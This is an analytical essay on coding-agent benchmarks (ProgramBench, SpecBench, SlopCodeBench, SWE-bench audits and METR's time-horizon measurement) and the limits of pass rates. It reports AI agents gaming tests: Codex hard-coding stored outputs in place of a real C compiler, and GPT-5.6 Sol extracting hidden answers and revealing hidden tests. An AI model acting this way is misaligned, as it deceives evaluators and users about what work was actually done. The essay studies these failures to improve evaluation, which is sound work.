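*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a counterexample from seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences. According to the essay, the tests use two seqtk commands that the agent's documentation doesn't mention. If this is right, the audit missed at least one program, and a rather small one, since Yang and colleagues list seqtk among their easy tasks. Yang and colleagues count a program's own help messages as documentation, so the disagreement may be about whether seqtk's help lists the two commands, which anyone with the task files can check by running seqtk.

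Even one undiscoverable test makes a program practically impossible to solve under the strict standard, though it hardly changes the share of tests passed. A few such tests in each program could therefore explain why agents solved almost no programs, but not why Opus 4.7 failed about half of all the tests. Undiscoverable behaviour would have to be very common to explain that failure rate, and neither the essay nor the other critics show that it is.

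The scoring rightly ignores tests that the original program itself failed. A reader who commented on the essay found notes of such failures on about 10% of one program's tests, which looked like another fault. The notes are evidence that the agent sometimes wrote bad tests and that the researchers' check caught them.

The same reader noticed that on one program Sonnet 4.6 passed 71.5% of the tests and Opus 4.7 only 2.9%, and thought something must be broken. It might be, but a single mistake in Opus 4.7's program that affects every command, such as a crash at startup, could also produce this result. With one attempt per model, we can't tell how often Opus 4.7 would fail so badly.

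The agent's ability to run any command means only that success is possible in principle. An agent rebuilding a calculator can learn from the original whether -2^2 is 4 or -4, but only if it thinks to try a negative number with a power. For a program with hundreds of options, it can try only a tiny fraction of the combinations in six hours. Yang and colleagues reasonably regard choosing what to try as part of the skill they want to measure. But it is a different skill from writing a large program once the required behaviour is clear, and a low score doesn't show which of the two an agent lacks.

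Human results would help, but Yang and colleagues didn't have anyone attempt the tasks. They guess that an average program would take a person or a team days to months. A programmer who attempted some MirrorCode tasks to provide a human baseline doubted that they had ever got a perfect score, even after writing tools to compare their program with the original on random inputs. Part of the difficulty was having to reproduce the original programs' bugs. People might therefore solve few ProgramBench programs too, though they could still pass far more of the tests than the models did.

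### Why the agents stopped early

Yang and colleagues found that the agent submitted its program voluntarily in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs. Only one run reached the 1,000-step limit, and the other unfinished runs ran out of time. The researchers conclude that the limits didn't hold the models back. If the agents had often run out of time, weak elicitation would be an obvious explanation for their scores.

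This is good evidence that the limits were not too tight, except for Opus 4.6, which ran out of time on 29 of its 200 tasks. It is weaker evidence against poor elicitation, because an agent that stops after a few minutes may have been able to do much better. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all its code in a single step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never modified an existing file. It could have run its program and the original on the same inputs and fixed any differences.

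The model affects when an agent stops, since Sonnet 4.6 made about 30 times as many calls as GPT-5.4 in the same scaffold. But the scaffold determines what happens next. mini-SWE-agent accepts the first submission as final, whereas Carlini's loop started a new session whenever Claude stopped. A loop like his would have sent GPT-5.4 back to work on its first version. The low scores in the simple scaffold are a fair measure of what these models did when they could decide for themselves that they had finished, but not of what they could have built if the scaffold had kept them working.

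More work may not have helped much. Yang and colleagues found only weak correlations between the share of tests passed and the number of calls (0.27) or the cost (0.21), and Opus 4.7 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at a third of the cost. However, agents may spend longer on harder programs, where they also score lower, which would hide some of the benefit of extra work. Sonnet 4.6, which made the most calls, had the best average on the 29 hardest programs, at 28.6%, against about 25% for each Opus model. The difference is small and comes from single runs, but it would fit with extra work helping on large programs.

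Agents rarely reached ProgramBench's six-hour limit when they were free to stop, but they might reach it if a scaffold made them keep working. Opus 4.7 needed 14 hours to rebuild gotree, so a ProgramBench agent working as thoroughly on a similar program would run out of time.

The lack of visible tests may have caused some of the early stopping. A MirrorCode agent can run the visible tests, see that 40 still fail, and carry on. A ProgramBench agent has to invent its own comparisons with the original program, and if its own version passes the few it has thought of, it has no particular reason to continue.

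### What it would take to isolate the tests

The visible tests may explain part of the difference between 56% and 0%. Agents can use them to check whether they have finished, and each test is also an example of how to use the program, which can make up for poor documentation. But the two benchmarks also use different programs, documentation, budgets and scaffolds, and any of these could account for part of the difference. MirrorCode's creators screened out programs that seemed unfair, so the documentation and the choice of programs are connected. A statistical adjustment wouldn't separate these effects, because no program in the comparison ran under both sets of conditions.

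*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* proposes giving agents feedback from the tests, either as a count of failures or as detailed error messages. This would make a good experiment if researchers reserved some tests for scoring. They could show agents half of each program's tests in one set of runs and none in another, then score both sets of runs on the remaining half. If the model, scaffold, programs and budget stayed the same, a consistent difference in scores would be due to the visible tests.

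To help settle the dispute over early stopping, the scaffold could also reject the first few submissions in half of the runs with visible tests and half of those without, and prompt the agent to look for more differences from the original program. If agents without tests then improved greatly, much of their failure on ProgramBench came from stopping too soon. If the extra work helped only agents that could see tests, the others had lacked information about what to fix. Running all four combinations on all 200 programs would cost about $3,000 at Opus 4.7's $3.81 per program, plus the cost of the extra work.

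## SpecBench and what visible tests miss

With visible tests, an agent can check whether it has finished, which ProgramBench's agents couldn't easily do. But an agent that passes those tests may still have built less than the user asked for. *SpecBench*, which Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI released in May 2026, measures how much is missing. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, whose reference implementation has about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000.

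### One feature at a time

For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code with functions to fill in, and visible tests that each check one feature. The held-out tests combine the features. One task is to build an SQL database, a program that stores tables and answers queries about them. Separate visible tests check whether a query can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might need all three in one query, for example to list the departments with more than ten employees.

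The specification requires the features to work together, so the held-out tests shouldn't require anything the specification doesn't. Each task also has a reference implementation that passes both suites, which shows that a perfect score is possible.

Zhao and colleagues measure the gap between the share of visible tests a program passes and the share of held-out tests it passes. One agent's database passed all the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so passing one more or one fewer changes the gap by about 9 points.

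The gap alone doesn't measure quality, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. Some of the agents' C compilers had no gap because they failed every test.

### Longer programs and weaker models

The researchers made about 2,000 runs. They used GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and six other models, including versions of DeepSeek and Kimi, in OpenCode. An outer loop repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its program. In one version of the loop, the agent always continued from its latest program, and in another it kept the program with the best visible score. A third version, AIDE, branched from high-scoring programs and tried several directions.

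Most scores on the visible tests ended up close to 100%, but scores on the held-out tests were much lower. The gap for Opus 4.6 was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the loop.

Longer programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference implementation. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the number of ways features can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950, and nobody writes a visible test for each pair.

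The trend has other possible causes. Long and short tasks have about the same number of visible tests (54 and 53 on average), so the long programs have one test per 840 lines and the short ones have one per 100. With proportionally more tests, the long programs might have had smaller gaps. Programming language is also a confound, because seven of the nine shortest tasks are in Python and all the longest are in C or Go. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

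Stronger models had smaller gaps, although their visible scores were hardly better than weaker models' scores. Someone who chose a cheaper, weaker model by its visible score would therefore not notice its larger gap. The researchers ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, which is a crude measure of programming ability. They also ran the GPT and Claude models in different scaffolds from the rest.

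Weak elicitation may account for some of the gap. The Opus 4.6 runs cost about $3 on average, whereas Carlini spent just under $20,000 on a compiler with the same model. However, the gap didn't reliably shrink as the loop went on, and in several setups it grew, so continuing it against the same visible tests would probably not have fixed these programs.

### A fake compiler and a database in pieces

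On the C compiler task, Codex wrote a program that couldn't compile anything. Codex had run the test programs through GCC and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its program recognised each test program and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the run, the same model had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The scaffold, AIDE, discarded it in favour of the useless table because the table had the higher visible score.

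This is test-gaming, which means passing tests without doing what the specification requires. Zhao and colleagues found it was rare. Much more often, the agent had written working code for each feature but hadn't connected the features. In the database with the 65-point gap, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. A calculator would fail in the same way if it handled -3 and 2*3 correctly but gave an error for 2*-3.

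SpecBench calls its measure the "reward hacking gap" and says that any positive value reflects an agent gaming the tests. Its own examples contradict this, since it says the agent that built the database wasn't deliberately cheating. A careful programmer who had tested each feature separately might have made the same mistake. The combined tests are also harder, so we should expect some gap even without gaming.

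A third suite could separate the two kinds of failure by checking one feature at a time, as the visible tests do, but with new inputs. The fake compiler would fail it, and the disconnected database would pass. MirrorCode's held-out tests are closer to this because they are variants of its visible tests.

### Giving the agent harder tests

Agents may miss combinations because no visible test includes them, so Zhao and colleagues added tests that do. The results were mixed. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, a difference of about three held-out tests. On the C compiler, it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The researchers conclude that better tests help when an agent could do the work but missed that it was needed, and that some combinations are too hard for it.

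That is plausible, but a change in the gap is poor evidence for it. Harder visible tests can shrink the gap by lowering the visible score, even if the programs are no better. The held-out scores would show whether the programs had improved.

Test suites can also omit a whole kind of requirement, as happened with Anthropic's C compiler, CCC. When Zhao and colleagues ran CCC on their compiler tests, it passed 97.8% of the 46 visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones. The second figure is probably inflated, because 150 of the held-out tests came from GCC's torture tests, which Carlini's agents had used. If CCC passed all 150, it passed only 99 of the other 149, or 66%.

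Most of CCC's failures were on 61 tests that contain invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. CCC compiled these programs when it should have rejected them. Jones had found the same weakness. The torture tests contain only valid programs, so they gave the agents no reason to add the missing checks. The agents weren't gaming the tests, and a compiler can pass 99% of such tests with almost no error checking.

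### Requirements that arrive in stages

SpecBench's agents know all the requirements from the start, but the users of most real programs keep asking for changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has an agent write a small program and then extend its own code several times. It has 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. At later checkpoints the tool must handle other languages, search by the structure of the code and fix what it finds. An agent that wrote its first version for Python alone may have to rewrite most of it.

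The agent sees the specification and some examples but no test suite. Each checkpoint starts a new session, and the agent carries over only its code.

Orlanski and colleagues score each checkpoint in three ways. The strict solve rate counts a checkpoint only if the program passes all its tests and those of every earlier checkpoint. The isolated rate leaves out the earlier tests. The core rate counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows, leaving out unusual cases and error handling. These are the rates on the leaderboard in late November 2026, from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, along with a measure of code decay called erosion:

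| Model and reasoning setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, xhigh | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 |

The scoring rule affects the results far more than the model does. Astra's best run solved 136 of the 196 checkpoints by the core rule but only 32 by the strict one. GPT-5.5, a much older model, solved 29 by the strict rule, three fewer than Astra. Opus 5.5 is ahead of both by the core rule. The strict rule is harsh because a mistake at the second checkpoint also fails every later one unless the agent repairs it. But users expect old features to keep working, and a test suite that covers only the latest feature wouldn't reveal that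 an agent had broken an older one.

### Measuring code decay

Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every decision in it. Orlanski and colleagues score each function by multiplying its cyclomatic complexity by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total score that comes from functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10.

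Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 2 and 25 lines each. The large function counts for 20 × √100 = 200. The small ones count for 2 × √25 = 10 each, or 100 together. Erosion is 200 / 300, or about 0.67. That is close to the average for the agents' programs in the paper (0.68) and about twice the average for 473 human-written projects (0.34).

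The researchers also measure verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Verbosity averaged 0.44 in the agents' code and 0.19 in the human projects. As the agents extended their programs, erosion rose in 77% of cases and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function that Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints because the agent added nearly identical code for each new option.

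The leaderboard's verbosity figures are less reliable. Snorkel AI lists 83% of Astra's lines as matching wasteful patterns but gives Astra a verbosity of 0.16. By Snorkel AI's own definition, it should be at least 0.83.

Pass rates don't measure this decay, since a program with one enormous function can pass the same tests as a tidy one. It is less clear whether the decay matters to agents. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the strict solve rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If eroded code made later changes much harder for agents, the tidier programs should have done better at later checkpoints. Problems with three to eight checkpoints may be too short to show this benefit, and people who have to read the code may care about erosion sooner.

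### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's auditors chose 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, so the problems weren't a random sample. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the auditors judged 82 of the 138 (59.4%) faulty.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the fix. In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which is not named in the task description, so an agent that fixes the bug under any other function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that was missing from the description. For example, one task described a single error in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a fix for three errors.

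The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the unaudited problems were all sound, a model that solved everything except the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for improvement. A model can also pass a faulty test by remembering the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible, and on one of them the model's reasoning included details from the project's release notes.

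An audit that starts from failures will mostly find tests that are too strict. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers thought such tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review.

SpecBench's reference implementations pass every test, but so did the original fixes in SWE-bench Verified, including the one with get_annotation. A reference implementation shows that a test can be passed, but not whether the test would reject a different correct program. Some of SpecBench's gap could come from held-out tests that reject correct programs, and engineers could check this by reviewing a sample of the failures.

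### Three ways to count a cheating run

Even with sound tests, evaluators have to decide what to do when an agent breaks the rules. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon (in human working time) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In METR's basic ReAct scaffold, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, much as ProgramBench's agents had looked up source code online. On another, its trial submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests.

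METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

To see how one set of runs can give such different results, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three fairly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if METR leaves them out, and 70% if they count as successes. A time horizon magnifies these differences because it is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so a few cheating runs on long tasks can change the time horizon a lot.

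Without cheating, each of these runs would have either succeeded or failed, so the first and last rules give the lowest and highest estimates that the runs allow. Excluding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The choice of rule also changes how the model ranks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 71 hours would be far above both.

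METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. Repeating the affected tasks with the loopholes closed would give a better answer. METR could also reword the instructions, since it believes their wording affects how often a model cheats.

### What a pass rate establishes

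A pass rate shows how a program behaved on one set of tests, under one rule for counting successes. To predict how it will behave elsewhere, a reader has to know how the tests relate to the program's intended use. Suppose a program handles all 300 inputs drawn at random from real use after it was finished. Its failure rate in that use is probably below 1%, because a program that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time.

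Visible tests don't support this kind of inference. The SQL database passed all 15 of its visible tests but failed 65% of the held-out ones. The visible tests used simpler queries, and the agent could keep changing the program until it passed them. If they had been random examples of the same kinds of query as the held-out tests, a program with that failure rate would have passed all 15 about once in seven million tries.

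Regehr's tests of the repaired C compiler come closer to a random sample. He found no miscompilations in about 200,000 Csmith programs, so the failure rate on programs of that kind is probably below 1.5 in 100,000. This is much stronger evidence than a 99% pass rate on a suite the agents had worked against. But Csmith generates only valid programs, so these tests give no evidence about the missing error checks either.

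A pass rate also requires work that can be checked automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers some work that can't be. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.
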